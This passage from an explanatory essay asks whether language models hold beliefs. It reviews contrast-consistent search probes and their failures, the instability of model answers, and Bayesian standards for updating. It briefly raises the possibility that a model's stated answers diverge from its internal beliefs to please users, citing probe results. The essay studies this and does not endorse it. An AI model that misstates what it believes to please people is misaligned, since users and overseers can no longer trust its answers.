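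No real set of questions would contain such words, so another experiment added a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice correctly identifying the topics of texts, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search then gave Alice's wrong answer for those texts.

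In these experiments, the search for the model's own beliefs seems to have found those of the kind of imitated writer Andreas describes. Farquhar and colleagues caution that in the experiment with the explicit opinion, the probe may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the last word of the text. But they expect the general problem to persist even if researchers add more rules of logic to the loss, because another person's beliefs can obey those rules just as well as the model's own can.

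Levinstein and Herrmann found a simpler failure when they tried the method on plain statements and their negations. The probe's loss was low, but its accuracy was only 50–57%. In the last layer, it gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.968 and statements with "not" an average of 0.035. It had learned to detect negation, which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent.

The search was also unsuited to measuring credences, because training pushed the probe towards certainty whatever the model's own confidence. If a model were only 60% confident of a claim, a probe that reported 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation would have a loss of 0.16, while one that reported 0.99 and 0.01 would have a loss of almost zero.

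### When should a belief change?

People's beliefs mostly stay the same from one day to the next and usually change for a reason, whereas a language model's answers can change because of a small difference in the wording of a question. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two ways to respond.

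One way to resolve contradictions between conversations is to say that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. The agent playing chess with you today needn't share any goals with the one that wrote you a poem yesterday. But then we could no longer say that the model knows where the Eiffel Tower is, only that the agent in a particular conversation does. This approach also doesn't resolve contradictions within a single conversation.

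The other response is that the model's beliefs are stable and only its statements vary, perhaps to please different users. A result from Burns and colleagues seems to fit this view. They put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to see whether models would go on to answer wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so something in the hidden states still separated right answers from wrong ones.

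That may not be the model's stable belief. Farquhar and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on questions about common misconceptions, using three ordinary prompt wordings. For Chinchilla, the probes were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. If the probes had been measuring what the model believed, this instruction shouldn't have mattered. To show that a model is hiding a stable belief, researchers need a method of measuring it whose results are more stable than the model's answers.

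Complete stability would also count against a model having beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that to believe something, one must be able to change one's mind in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a chatbot can meet this requirement although its parameters stay fixed while people use it. They say it can still learn from what it reads during a conversation, even if it forgets this afterwards.

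The usual standard for such learning is Bayesian. If P₀ gives somebody's credences before she learns E, and E is all that she learns, her new credence in a claim p should be

P₁(p) = P₀(p | E)

which is the credence she previously gave to p on the supposition that E was true. Herrmann and Levinstein leave stability over time out of their four standards, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires it. They think it may be reasonable to require some stability within a single conversation. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that the Bayesian norm applies to present models at all, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive anything. When researchers edit a fact in a model's parameters, they change the model without giving it a reason. But if the model aims at the truth, its beliefs after the edit should still fit together.

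A fair test of stability would therefore vary the wording and the evidence separately. If a user mentions that her friend thinks the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model that believes it is in Paris should keep saying so, however she phrases the question. If she shows it detailed and credible reports that engineers have taken the tower apart and rebuilt it in Rome, the model should become less confident that the tower is in Paris, and it should change its travel advice as well as its answer about the tower's location.
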